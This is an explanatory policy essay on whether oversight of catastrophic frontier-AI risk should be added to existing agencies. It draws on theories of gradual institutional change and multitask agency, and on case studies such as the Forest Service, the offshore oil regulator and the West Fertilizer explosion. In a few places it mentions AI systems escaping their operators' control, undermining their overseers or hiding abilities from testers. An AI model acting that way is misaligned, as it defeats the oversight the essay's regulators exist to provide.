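# Should oversight of catastrophic AI risk be added to existing institutions?

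## Gradual institutional change and the question for frontier AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments watch these models partly because of catastrophic risk, the risk of very large harm, such as an attack with mass-casualty weapons, a major cyberattack, or the loss of human control over an AI system. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, outlines several routes to such harm. A small group could use AI to engineer a pathogen and release it. An AI system in charge of an energy grid could fail and cause other systems to fail too. Very capable systems could also act in ways that undermine the people overseeing them.

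Governments find it easier to assign rules to an existing agency when the rules cover particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medical devices. Medical devices already have a regulator, which can assess the software in a scanner much as it assesses the scanner itself. A frontier model has no obvious regulator because it isn't built for a particular use. Any ability it has to help someone build weapons is in the same model that drafts letters and debugs code, and is present before the developer sells the model to anyone.

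Suppose a company has just finished training a new frontier model, and the government wants someone outside the company to find out whether it can help build a biological weapon, break into well-defended networks or escape its operators' control. The government can give the job to an existing agency, perhaps a product-safety regulator or a cyber-security centre, or it can create a new one. The existing agency or law that receives the extra duty is the host. A host already has staff, lawyers and legal powers, but a legislature gave it its purpose for other reasons, often decades earlier. A new agency has the right purpose from the start but few of those resources. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, similarly divides proposals for regulating advanced AI into those that use existing authorities, laws or institutions and those that would establish new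 ones.

### Four modes of change

Political scientists have studied additions to existing institutions for more than twenty years, mostly in welfare and labour policy. In the *Introduction* to a 2005 volume on rich democracies, Streeck and Thelen objected that other scholars recognized only revolutions as major change and treated the changes they observed as minor adjustments that kept the existing system going. Mahoney and Thelen (2010) built on this work in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* and sorted gradual change into four modes.

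Displacement means replacing existing rules with new ones. It can be sudden, as in a revolution, or slow, as when market institutions in China drew people away from state-controlled ones.

Layering means adding new rules or duties on top of or beside existing ones, which stay in force. The term comes from Eric Schickler's work on the US Congress. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, quotes Schickler's account of reformers who get around a well-defended institution "by adding new institutions rather than dismantling the old". Mahoney and Thelen give the example of school vouchers, where a government leaves its neighbourhood schools as they are but lets parents take public money elsewhere. Over time, the vouchers are likely to disturb both the schools and the local financing that supports them.

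In drift, a rule's effect changes because the world changes while the rule stays the same. Hacker introduced the idea to explain how American social protection shrank while the programmes survived. In 1974 Congress passed a law on workplace benefits with a clause, hardly noticed at the time, that exempted health plans financed directly by employers from state regulation. Companies rushed to set up such plans. After that, they only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which kept obstructing state efforts to help the growing number of uninsured people. Hacker argues that drift is often deliberate, since people who like the new effect of an old rule can preserve it by blocking revision.

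Conversion means using an existing rule for a new purpose without changing its text. For example, the US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and politicians and judges used that clause to support labour rights in the New Deal and civil rights in the 1960s.

Mahoney and Thelen separate the modes by asking what happens to the old rules and whether anyone introduces new ones:

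| Mode | Do the old rules go? | Does anyone neglect them? | Does their effect or use change? | Does anyone add new rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Layering | No | No | No | Yes |
| Drift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conversion | No | No | Yes | No |

The dashes mark questions that no longer apply once the old rules are gone. In the table, layering leaves the impact of the old rules unchanged, but Mahoney and Thelen also define it as an addition that changes how the original rules structure behaviour, and the voucher example depends on that change. The most likely reconciliation is that the old rules work as before on the day of the amendment and the effect on them builds up later.

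Under this scheme, a new AI agency would rarely count as displacement, because most countries have no earlier frontier-AI regulator to remove. It would also be a layer, added alongside the older agencies. The disputed kind of layering gives the new duty to a host organisation that already has other work to do.

### When each mode is likely

According to Mahoney and Thelen, the likely mode of change depends on two conditions. The first is whether defenders of the status quo have strong or weak means of blocking change, called veto possibilities, which may come from a single powerful opponent or from many points at which somebody has to agree. The second is how much discretion the existing rules leave to the people who interpret and enforce them.

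| | Low discretion | High discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong veto possibilities | Layering | Drift |
| Weak veto possibilities | Displacement | Conversion |

When defenders of a rule can veto its repeal and its wording leaves little room for interpretation, reformers can still add something new alongside it. Social Democrats across Europe, for example, have kept conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not keep them from adding voluntary supplementary ones. Conservatives hope that the balance will shift towards the private schemes in the long run.

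Where vetoes are strong and discretion is high, the old rule is just as safe from repeal. Its defenders can also block open reinterpretation, because on this account a veto covers how officials apply a rule. But officials can neglect a rule without anyone's consent. Keeping an institution effective as the world changes takes active work, and defenders who can block changes may be unable to make repairs. Mahoney and Thelen point to workplace safety in the United States, where results under the same statute have varied widely from one president to the next, depending on how vigorously the safety agency enforced it.

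Where vetoes are weak, no one can effectively protect the old rule. If the rule is also precise, people who dislike it have nothing to reinterpret and no reason to work around it, so they replace it (displacement). If it is loose, they can turn it to their own ends without the trouble of replacing it (conversion).

The grid is less settled than it looks. Hacker drew a similar one in 2004, based on barriers to formal change and barriers to internal conversion, and no cell holds the same type of change in both. Where barriers to formal change are strong, Hacker expects drift if a policy is hard to convert and conversion if it is easy. Hacker expects layering only where the political system lets new legislation through but the old policy is hard to convert, and outright revision where both barriers are weak. Mahoney and Thelen adapted their grid from a later version of Hacker's.

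The two versions differ over what a veto blocks. For Mahoney and Thelen, it blocks changes to the old rule but not the addition of a new one alongside it. Hacker argues that adding a new layer also requires legislation, so whoever can stop legislation can stop the layer. He points out that American conservatives added tax breaks for private retirement saving when elections gave them an opening, in the early 1980s, the late 1990s and the early 2000s. Both situations can arise with frontier AI. A short amendment that gives an existing agency one more duty may pass where a bill for a whole new agency would fail, as Mahoney and Thelen would expect. Where no AI statute can pass, Hacker's grid is the better guide, and officials will either stretch their existing powers or see them become outdated.

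### Likely layers and good ones

Neither grid shows whether a government ought to layer. Mahoney and Thelen explain when layering is likely, but it can be likely because every better option is blocked. They also focus mainly on what happens to the old institution. With vouchers and supplementary pensions, the worry is that the addition will gradually weaken the core institution. With a duty to prevent AI catastrophes, the greater worry is that the existing institution will weaken the new duty.

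That can happen by dilution, where the new duty exists on paper but gets too little effort, money or power to work. An agency with an established task and a steady flow of complaints about it may never get round to the new one. It can also happen by distortion, where the host carries out the duty in a way that serves its own older purpose or a superior's aims. A cyber-security agency told to test frontier models might test them thoroughly for hacking skill but only briefly for biological risks. Its reports would be accurate but omit most of what the legislature wanted to know.

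An institution that starts weak can become strong. The standard example is the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Mahoney and Thelen take from the political scientist Robert Lieberman. The provision of the 1964 Civil Rights Act that created the commission nearly failed in Congress, and the version that passed was weak more or less by design. The commission's officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and the courts interpreted the law broadly. Mahoney and Thelen judge the result to be one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

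This offers supporters of modest AI legislation some, but limited, encouragement. The commission was a new body created to address employment discrimination, so its officials had no older mission competing for their attention. It also had organised allies with plaintiffs, since a worker whom an employer has turned away can go to court. But a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims to bring a case, and the companies an AI agency oversees are best placed to contest its reading of its mandate.

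A vague mandate can also grow in the wrong direction. In 1982 a Socialist government in France passed the Auroux reforms to strengthen trade unions in the workplace. Employers used ambiguities in the laws to build company-level forms of worker representation that competed with the unions, and the unions ended up weaker. Mahoney and Thelen argue that whoever applies a rule decides much of what it means, which fits both cases. For a new AI duty, who staffs the host institution and who regularly visits it may therefore matter as much as the text.

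### Criticisms of the theory

Capoccia, in *When do institutions "bite"?*, accepts that gradual change is common but objects to the theory's picture of institutions. If actors are always reinterpreting rules, evading them and regrouping around them, institutions seem easy to reshape. The theory has no proper place for an institution that stays stable for decades because it affects what people want and what they think they can get. It mostly treats stability as superficial, with drift or conversion going on underneath. Capoccia also finds the grid's two conditions incomplete. They assume that change comes from deliberate elite strategies, although the theory elsewhere relies on pressure from below, through people who stop complying and coalitions that shift.

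Capoccia proposes that two things let incumbents resist this pressure. One is control over the timing of reform. Incumbents who set the agenda can put off a decision until the public has lost interest, and by then the reformers' coalition has usually broken up. This mechanism applies to AI with little change. Wilkinson and colleagues describe crises as openings that close when attention moves on or a new crisis arrives. After an incident, a host that would rather not have strong AI duties can delay the decision by commissioning a review, without having to argue against the duties.

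The other is the entrenchment of cultural categories, meaning shared ideas about what kind of thing a rule is meant to cover. Where these ideas are firmly held, people who stretch a rule meet disapproval even if its wording allows the stretch. Product-safety officials, and the judges who review their decisions, may think of a product as something on sale. By Capoccia's reasoning, they would resist applying product-safety rules to a model still running only inside the company that trained it. This limits conversion as a route to frontier-AI oversight, and the two-by-two leaves it out because discretion there depends on how loose the rules are.

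A more practical difficulty is telling the modes apart. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, complain that scholars have written a great deal about drift, conversion and layering without producing clear empirical indicators of them. For example, an agency with a twenty-year-old statutory duty to collect reports of serious industrial incidents might publish guidance that counts dangerous behaviour by an AI model as an incident. This would be conversion, because the statute's wording is unchanged, but also layering, because the guidance adds a new rule on top of an old one. If the agency then never asked any company for a report, an observer could fairly call the result drift.

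Frontier AI arrangements are also hard to classify because they are only a few years old, and Mahoney and Thelen stress that gradual change often shows up only over a long period. Their opening example, the British House of Lords, took most of a century to change from a bastion of landowners to a defender of civil liberties. The labels are still useful for describing which text a government changed at a given time, which it left alone, and which old power it put to a new use. They are much less useful for predicting where the arrangement will end up.

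### The case for existing bodies and the case for new ones

The usual argument for giving the job to an existing agency is speed. Such an agency can start quickly because it already has an office, a payroll and staff who know how to get information from companies. It may also have powers to demand documents, inspect premises or impose fines, and courts have had years to clarify the limits of those powers. A new agency needs a statute before it has any of this, and the statute may never pass. The strength of the argument depends on what the existing powers cover, since authority to recall a dangerous product is of little use if the danger arises before there is a product.

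Wilkinson and colleagues studied how crises lead to new international governance, looking closely at the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. They conclude that governance change after a crisis depends on pathways such as legal mandates, international forums and emergency procedures. Crises speed up the use of these mechanisms but "rarely create them from scratch". In the financial crisis, power went mainly to central banks, finance ministries and the G20, all of which already existed. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the International Atomic Energy Agency gave governments a place to negotiate nuclear safety rules. If AI policy changes mostly in the weeks after a crisis, it will change through the institutions that exist at the time.

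The finding is plausible, but it rests on three cases that the researchers picked to show three different styles of response. Such a sample cannot establish how often crises produce new institutions. The finding also concerns coordination between states, where founding an institution takes a treaty or something close to one, while a national legislature can create an agency by majority vote.

The WannaCry case suggests that a new specialised body can also be useful if it is set up before a crisis. The attack hit more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Private firms led the first response together with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had only recently opened but was ready when the attack came. Chatham House similarly recommends formal crisis roles for the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that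 several countries have set up to study and test advanced models, because they already have testing partnerships and agreements with the leading companies that other institutions lack. These institutes count as existing bodies today, but a few years ago creating one would have been the new-agency option. The historical argument supports having something in place early, and adding to an older institution is only one way of doing that.

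Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, gives the best general statement of the case for new bodies. Stix expects governments to need increasingly specialised institutions as they move from ethical principles to binding rules, and suggests that building a suitable one might be quicker, cheaper and more effective than restructuring an existing one, though the paper does not measure the costs. This directly addresses the argument that using existing institutions is faster. An agency's mandate can be amended quickly, but getting the agency to hire different people, buy different equipment and focus on a different kind of failure can take years and use up political goodwill. Expertise is the hardest part. Few people can judge whether a model has concealed an ability from its testers, and an agency that promotes staff for their knowledge of consumer products or taxation will struggle to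 attract them.

Stix also argues that institutions are hard to change once they exist, and that those set up in the early years of a technology will shape what governments can do about it later. Since even experts disagree about how AI will develop, nobody can design an institution now that will meet every need in ten years' time. This is as much a reason to hesitate as to build a proper AI agency early, because a new agency designed around a mistaken picture of the technology will be as hard to change as any other. Stix recognises that deciding against new institutions has lock-in effects too. Stix also concedes the main argument for relying on existing institutions, which is that governments often fall back on them and on existing legal texts in moments of unexpected change because doing so can be quicker.

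The disagreement therefore depends on facts about particular host agencies: whether the agency has power over a model at the stage when the danger arises, whether it can hire people who understand what they are testing, and whether its leaders will commit money and political capital to the new duty when an older one also needs them. A government with a suitable host may not need a new agency, but if its only candidate lacks both the power and the staff, it gains little by building on an existing institution.

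### Six questions for comparing arrangements

Six questions make these matters comparable across laws as different as a chemical safety act and an export rule. They do not come from any single published framework, although capacity is also one of the three axes Stix uses to describe institutions.

The *trigger* is the event or fact that starts a legal duty, which might be the size of a training run, the release of a model or a reported accident. A duty that starts only after an accident does little to prevent the first one. *Reach* is which actors the duty binds and at what stage (training, internal use, release or deployment). A rule that binds only sellers does not cover a company that keeps its most capable model for its own staff. *Powers* are what the overseer may do once the duty applies, from requesting a document to halting a release.

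*Capacity* is the people, money, equipment and access that the overseer has for this duty, which may be a small fraction of the agency's total. *Priority* is the duty's rank among the host's other tasks when they compete. Weak capacity and low priority are the usual signs of dilution. Distortion is harder to spot, because a host may rank the duty high for reasons of its own. *Permanence* is how hard the duty is to remove and how easily a government can later strengthen it. These two aims can conflict, because a statute is harder than a minister's order both to undo and to improve.

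The answers mean little unless each layered arrangement is compared with both a new body and no action. The new body should be an agency that the same legislature could actually have passed, and the comparison should include the years it would have spent hiring and the chance that the bill would have died in committee. Every host looks poor next to an ideal AI agency that is fully staffed and above politics. Almost any host looks good compared with no action, which leaves the old rules to drift while the models improve, so even a weak duty may be worth having. But a weak duty can also persuade legislators that somebody is already dealing with the problem. If it delays a stronger law by five years, it may leave the public less safe than an obvious gap would have.

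## What happens when an agency is given a second task

A new duty can get too little effort even from an honest and competent agency, and economists have an explanation from research on pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks when the employer can measure only some of the results. One of its examples is a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Rewarding one task therefore affects the others, because it changes where people put their attention. The same reasoning applies when a legislature gives an agency a second task, with budgets and praise taking the place of pay.

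### A model of divided effort

Suppose an agency has an old task and a new one and chooses how much effort to put into each, e₁ and e₂. Each unit of effort earns a reward, b₁ or b₂, such as a larger budget or approval from legislators. Effort also has a cost, because staff time and managers' attention are limited. In a simple two-task version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agency picks the efforts that maximise

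b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ − ½(e₁² + e₂² + 2g·e₁e₂)

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort harder than the last. The number g, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks affect each other. Work on one makes work on the other harder when g is positive and easier when g is negative.

The agency adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it earns. For the old task this means b₁ = e₁ + g·e₂, and for the new one b₂ = e₂ + g·e₁. Solving the first equation for e₁ and putting the result into the second gives

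e₂ = (b₂ − g·b₁) / (1 − g²)

An agency with only the new task would set its effort on that task, e₂, equal to the reward for it, b₂. In the combined agency, if the tasks compete, the reward for the old task, b₁, reduces effort on the new one through the term g·b₁. The table shows the results for b₁ = 1.

| Arrangement | g | b₂ | Effort on old task | Effort on new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate agencies | – | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
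| One agency, tasks compete | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| One agency, tasks compete, lower reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One agency, tasks help each other | −0.5 | 0.6 | 1.73 | 1.47 |

When the tasks compete, the new one gets less than a quarter of the effort it would get in a separate agency, while the old one loses little. Cutting the reward further, from 0.6 to 0.5, ends work on the new task. When the tasks help each other, the new one gets more than twice as much effort as it would in a separate agency. The comparison leaves out the cost and delay of setting up a second agency.

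A legislature that wanted 0.6 units of effort on the new task from the combined agency with competing tasks would have to raise b₂, the reward for that task, to 0.95. It could instead lower b₁, the reward for the old task. With b₁ at 0.6, effort on the new task rises to 0.4, but effort on the old task falls to 0.4. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if nobody can measure a task at all, weakening the rewards for competing work is the only way to encourage it.

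In a real agency, g is positive when both tasks need the same scarce people, or when success at one makes the other harder. An agency that depends on companies' goodwill for voluntary reports risks losing those reports if it threatens the same companies with fines. Shared information, equipment or skills make g negative. A cyber-security agency that tests AI models for hacking ability learns about attacks it will later have to stop. Tests for biological risk would not help it in this way and would compete for the same budget.

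### Why preventing disasters earns little

Even when legislators care a great deal about the new task, the reward for it can be low. Holmstrom and Milgrom work out the reward that an employer, or here a legislature, should offer for unrelated tasks. With the costs used above, it is b = B / (1 + rσ²), where B is the value of a unit of effort to the legislature, σ² is the variance of the error in measuring performance, and r is how strongly the agency dislikes risk. If rσ² is two-thirds, a unit of effort worth 1 earns 0.6. As the measure gets noisier, the reward falls towards zero.

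Few public tasks are harder to measure than preventing rare disasters. Suppose a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, and a good agency halves it. The chance of going ten years without a disaster is then 90 per cent with the good agency and 82 per cent without it. Legislators can therefore learn almost nothing about whether an agency is good from a decade without a disaster. The drawbacks of prevention are easier to see, since companies complain at once when a regulator delays a product.

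In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, workers enjoy working up to a point, and on a fixed wage they will divide that much effort among their tasks as the employer asks. A fixed wage can therefore be better than a bonus when an important part of the job cannot be measured. By the same logic, an agency with weak rewards for all its tasks may take on a new duty because the law requires it. The agency is more likely to neglect the new duty if an existing task carries a strong reward, such as one for meeting a production target.

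### The Forest Service and its timber

*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) applies this theory to US federal agencies. Biber expects an agency to neglect a hard-to-measure goal when it conflicts with one that is easy to measure. This can happen even if the agency is neither lazy nor unduly influenced by industry.

Biber's main case is the US Forest Service. An 1897 law required the managers of the national forests to protect timber and water. Congress added recreation, grazing and wildlife in 1960, and in 1976 it required the service to maintain the diversity of plants and animals. Logging still kept rising through the late 1970s and the 1980s. In 1991 Congress's auditors found that the service spent very little on wildlife and regularly failed to do the monitoring it had promised in its plans.

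Timber was easy to count, and the service judged its field staff by their timber quotas. Wildlife was expensive to count, and one researcher in the mid-1980s estimated that tracking a single bird species in one forest could cost more than $1 million a year. The service could have worked harder on better measures, but its culture discouraged this. In the 1950s more than nine in ten of its professional staff were foresters, and the profession was devoted to growing and harvesting timber. Some of the planning software the service used in the 1970s and 1980s required a minimum harvest whatever the effect on other uses of the land. The service began to give the other goals more weight in the later 1980s and the 1990s, more than 25 years after Congress first widened its mandate. It did so partly because it had hired people from other professions.

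The case does not separate the effect of the agency's own habits from that of political pressure. Biber acknowledges that the Reagan administration and members of the appropriations committees, many of them from timber-producing states, pushed for more logging. In the model, b₁ was high partly because of this pressure.

### Scores for 144 agencies

Biber chose the Forest Service to illustrate a theory, so the case cannot show how common the problem is. *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan's 2012 Harvard dissertation, compared 144 US federal agencies using White House budget office data. The office scored about 1,000 government programmes between 2002 and 2008 on whether they achieved their goals. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.90 out of 100, against 56.94 for the rest. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. The gap was about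 9.5 points when Carrigan allowed for funding and for either the agency's political leaning or the department it belonged to.

Within the 38 agencies, regulatory programmes averaged 49.00 and other programmes 48.23, so both did about equally badly. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of dilution, because if the agencies were neglecting regulation in favour of their other work, their regulatory programmes should have scored lower. The 11 agencies that only regulated had the highest average of all, 63.30, so the scores also don't support the suggestion that regulators look bad because prevention yields no tangible product.

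Carrigan found that confusion about goals explains part of the gap, but not all of it. In staff surveys, 29.1 per cent of employees in the mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32 per cent in the other agencies. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* links such uncertainty to programmes that make staff support and restrain the same people or companies, such as funding researchers while also policing them. Carrigan suggests that mixed agencies also have more coordinating to do.

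The budget office scored agencies on goals they had agreed on with it, and an agency can meet its goals while a disaster is building up. Congress also didn't assign second tasks at random. The agencies that got them may have had harder jobs, so it doesn't follow that splitting one would raise its score by nine points.

### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

When an agency's tasks conflict, Congress has often split the agency. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. Through the 1960s and early 1970s, critics complained that its safety regulation was too weak. In 1974 Congress gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion to an Energy Research and Development Administration, whose work later passed to the Department of Energy.

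The split removed the most direct conflict, because the officials who judged a reactor's safety no longer worked for an agency that also had to help the industry grow. In the model, this removes the term g·b₁. Biber adds that a separate agency can build its hiring and sense of mission around a goal that is hard to measure. The split did not guarantee good regulation. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island happened under the new commission in 1979, though nobody can know whether the old one would have done better.

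But the separation left much of the government's reactor research in a different agency from the safety regulator, which then had to develop its own expertise or borrow it. Lee (2019) sees this as a general dilemma. An agency can keep to its core mission only if it gives some of its tasks less attention or Congress assigns them elsewhere, and both options have significant drawbacks.

### Splitting the offshore oil regulator

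The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and caused a huge oil spill. About a month later Ken Salazar, the Secretary of the Interior, announced that the department would break up the service because its missions conflicted. Many commentators agreed that combining these missions had made the service lax.

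Carrigan warns against accepting this diagnosis too quickly. The service was created to fix earlier failures. Before 1982, the US Geological Survey collected the revenue and supervised leases, while the Bureau of Land Management handled offshore lease sales. The House Appropriations Committee blamed this split for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". An independent commission found that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year, and that the Geological Survey, a scientific body, had never provided the financial management the job needed. The Survey is a clear example of a host agency whose staff did not suit the added duty.

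The merged service's revenue collectors and drilling inspectors also mostly worked in different states. In September 2008, 56 per cent of its accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and fewer than 1 per cent in Louisiana. Among engineers and investigators, 5 per cent worked in Colorado and 69 per cent in Louisiana. When oil companies corrected their production figures, the offshore staff did not pass the corrections on to the revenue staff. Revenue collectors who could not get basic data from the offshore division were in a poor position to make it be lenient with drillers.

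Other causes of laxity had little to do with the service's structure. Until 2007, staff at one Louisiana office accepted meals, tickets to sporting events, and hunting and fishing trips from the companies they oversaw. One employee said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that some had been friends with industry staff all their lives. Carrigan also considers political and public pressure for more drilling important, and this would have affected a regulator of any design. The argument is weaker for leasing and safety, which belonged to the same division and worked closely together, so a conflict between those two could still have mattered.

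The agency was easiest to split where its functions had had little contact, and so little conflict. The revenue office moved out in October 2010, largely intact. Separating leasing from safety took another year because the department found the two functions "tightly interconnected", and it still expected the new bureaus to need close coordination. The break-up also brought back some of the divisions that existed before 1982. A 2007 review had already found that onshore revenue data, which three bureaus had to share, was often incomplete or wrong. Carrigan finished the dissertation in May 2012, seven months after the break-up was complete, which was too early to judge whether drilling had become safer.

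In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), the book that followed the dissertation, Carrigan again concludes that combining competing missions can be better than separating them. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) reaches the same result with a formal model, in which coordination becomes more important as confusion over priorities gets worse. The two-task model above can't capture this because it uses a single number for how the tasks are related. Leasing and safety, for example, can conflict and still depend on the same geological surveys.

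### Between merging and splitting

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. Carrigan recounts the arguments. Fed chairman Ben Bernanke and former chairman Paul Volcker told Congress that the Fed's expertise made it uniquely suited to overseeing large banks. Supporters added that supervision gave the Fed information it needed for monetary policy. Critics replied that the Fed had given supervision too little attention because of its focus on monetary policy, and that it might hide problems at banks to protect its reputation.

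Congress left supervision where it was but created a vice chairman with specific responsibility for it. It took consumer protection away from several agencies, however, and gave it to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau was formally part of the Federal Reserve, but it had a head appointed by the president and no other mission. Just over a year after its creation, it had a budget of $356 million. This kind of arrangement gives the new duty staff and leaders who are responsible for nothing else, without requiring a wholly independent agency. Coordination is still necessary, as the two halves of the Minerals Management Service showed.

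Biber also describes leaving the tasks together and having a second agency check the first. Biber argues that splitting tasks makes little sense when they depend on each other, as logging, mining and grazing on the same land do. The second agency may only be able to comment on decisions, or it may be able to block them. Under the Endangered Species Act, for example, federal agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service about whether their actions would drive a species to extinction, and private groups can sue to enforce the law. Biber expects a power to block decisions to change behaviour more than a power to comment, but also to cause more litigation and delay. For frontier AI, an existing regulator could keep the power to act against a company while a specialist body assessed the model. The specialist body would still need its own experts, and the regulator would need enough expertise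 to understand the assessment.

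## Chemical plant accidents: duties added to three agencies

American law on chemical accidents combines several of these designs. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which makes companies tell state and local officials about the dangerous chemicals they keep. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to help prevent accidents. It gave one new duty to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, and another to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It also created a small body, the Chemical Safety Board, to investigate accidents. In 2006 Congress used a spending bill to give the Department of Homeland Security the job of protecting chemical plants from terrorists.

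All of these duties were layered onto existing agencies. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), its final report on a disaster in a small Texas city, gives the fullest account of how the layers worked together.

### What the law requires of a plant

OSHA's Process Safety Management standard took effect in May 1992 and has 14 parts. The most important is a hazard analysis, in which a company looks for ways its equipment or staff could fail, estimates the harm to workers, and checks whether an accident in one area of the site could cause another elsewhere. The company must also train its workers, test its equipment and audit itself. The standard mostly specifies results and lets companies choose among accepted engineering practices to achieve them.

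EPA's Risk Management Program followed in 1996 and focuses more on protecting people outside the plant. A company must estimate how far a worst-case release would spread, list its accidents from the past five years, prepare for emergencies, and file a plan with EPA and update it at least every five years. EPA sorts industrial processes into three levels of requirements. The lightest requirements apply to processes with no recent accident that affected the surrounding area and no school, hospital or other public place within reach of a worst-case release. The strictest level requires almost the same prevention measures as OSHA's standard. The 1990 law requires EPA to coordinate with OSHA so that companies don't face duplicate requirements.

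Under both programmes, the duty begins when a plant holds at least a set amount, called the threshold quantity, of a chemical on the agency's list. For anhydrous ammonia, a fertilizer stored under pressure, both thresholds are 10,000 pounds, or about 4.5 tonnes.

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which Homeland Security issued in 2007, used a longer list, of 322 chemicals. The threshold amounts depended on whether the danger was release, theft or sabotage. A company whose holdings were above a threshold had to file an online form called a Top-Screen. If the department then judged the plant to be high-risk, the company had to assess its weaknesses, write a security plan and admit inspectors. By September 2015 the department had received more than 50,000 forms and was regulating 3,182 high-risk plants.

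The Chemical Safety Board, which began work in 1998, investigates accidents and makes recommendations to companies, agencies and standards bodies. It has no enforcement authority (The Texas Tribune, 2016). In Biber's terms, it can comment on other agencies' work but not block it.

### The explosion at West

On the evening of 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, which supplied farmers around West, Texas, a city of about 2,800 people. About 20 minutes after the first emergency call, roughly 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. The blast killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injured more than 260 people. It damaged more than 150 buildings beyond the site, including three schools and a nursing home. Investigators still hadn't established what started the fire when the Board published its report in January 2016.

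Ammonium nitrate is a common fertilizer that can explode when it is heated and contaminated. The company kept 40 to 60 tons of it in wooden bins, in a building with no sprinklers or fire detectors. It also had 17 tons of anhydrous ammonia in nearby tanks. Five sets of federal rules could have applied to the ammonium nitrate.

| Rules | Did they cover the ammonium nitrate? | What had happened at West before 2013 |
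|---|---|---|
| OSHA, Process Safety Management | No, it was not on the list | The plant was also exempt for its ammonia, as a retailer |
| EPA, Risk Management Program | No, it was not on the list | The company filed plans for its ammonia in 1999, 2006 and 2011 |
| OSHA, explosives standard of 1971 | Yes, above 1,000 pounds | OSHA last inspected the plant in 1985 and cited it for other problems |
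| Homeland Security, CFATS | Yes, above 2,000 pounds | The company never filed a Top-Screen |
| Emergency planning act of 1986 | Yes, above 10,000 pounds | The company reported ammonium nitrate only in its 2012 filing |

Homeland Security's list included the chemical, but the department did not know the plant had any because it depended on companies to report themselves. The company had up to 120,000 pounds, 60 times the threshold. The Chemical Safety Board thinks a CFATS visit might have led someone to notice how the company was storing the fertilizer. That is speculative, since the inspectors would have come to look at security.

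State and local officials did receive the information. The company sent its 2012 filing to the state health department, the county's emergency planning committee and the volunteer fire department. But the county had left the plant out of its emergency plan because officials misread an exemption for farm chemicals, and the fire department had never held a drill there. The firefighters who went to the fire probably did not know that the fertilizer could detonate.

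OSHA's 1971 standard was the only one of the five that had rules for storing ammonium nitrate, and hardly anyone in the fertilizer business knew about it. Its title refers to explosives and blasting agents, and the section on fertilizer is in the middle. In 1997 the industry's main trade association wrongly told EPA that the standard did not apply to plants handling only ammonium nitrate. The Board counted 19 inspections nationwide that had led to citations under the fertilizer section before the explosion, the last in 1999.

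The standard was also out of date. OSHA had based it on industry fire codes from 1970. The code for ammonium nitrate went through several later editions, but OSHA's legal authority to adopt such codes expired in the mid-1970s. In 2013 the standard still allowed treated wooden bins and required sprinklers only for more than 2,500 tons of bagged ammonium nitrate.

The company paid more attention to the ammonia, which EPA regulated, than to the ammonium nitrate. When EPA cited the company in 2006 for failing to refile its plan, the owners had their insurer prepare a new one, with a hazard review and emergency procedures for an ammonia leak. The Board found that employees and emergency responders knew more about the dangers of the ammonia than about those of the ammonium nitrate. Some employees did not know that ammonium nitrate could explode, and many of the rest knew only because of the 1995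 Oklahoma City bombing. Staff knew the security rules about checking who was buying it but had not learned how to keep it away from fire.

### Why two lists omitted ammonium nitrate

OSHA chose the reactive chemicals for its list from those with the two highest danger ratings, 3 and 4, in an industry fire code. Ammonium nitrate had a rating of 3, so it should have qualified, and the Board concluded that OSHA had left it off by mistake. OSHA considered adding it in the late 1990s but gave up because of "resource constraints and other priorities". This is a plain example of dilution, since OSHA put its other work ahead of correcting one line of a list for more than a decade.

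EPA's omission was deliberate. In 1993 the agency considered listing reactive substances, including pure ammonium nitrate, but decided it had no sound way to estimate their effects on the surrounding area. It did list high explosives in 1994. The manufacturers' association sued, arguing in part that OSHA and three other agencies already controlled explosives well enough. EPA removed them in 1998 under a settlement in which the manufacturers promised to help local emergency responders. When several agencies have partial duties, a company can argue that one agency should stay out because another is already involved.

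The Board identified the gap well before West. In a 2002 study of 167 accidents involving reactive chemicals, it asked EPA to cover dangerous combinations of chemicals and conditions as well as single substances. More than ten years later, EPA had not begun to write such a rule.

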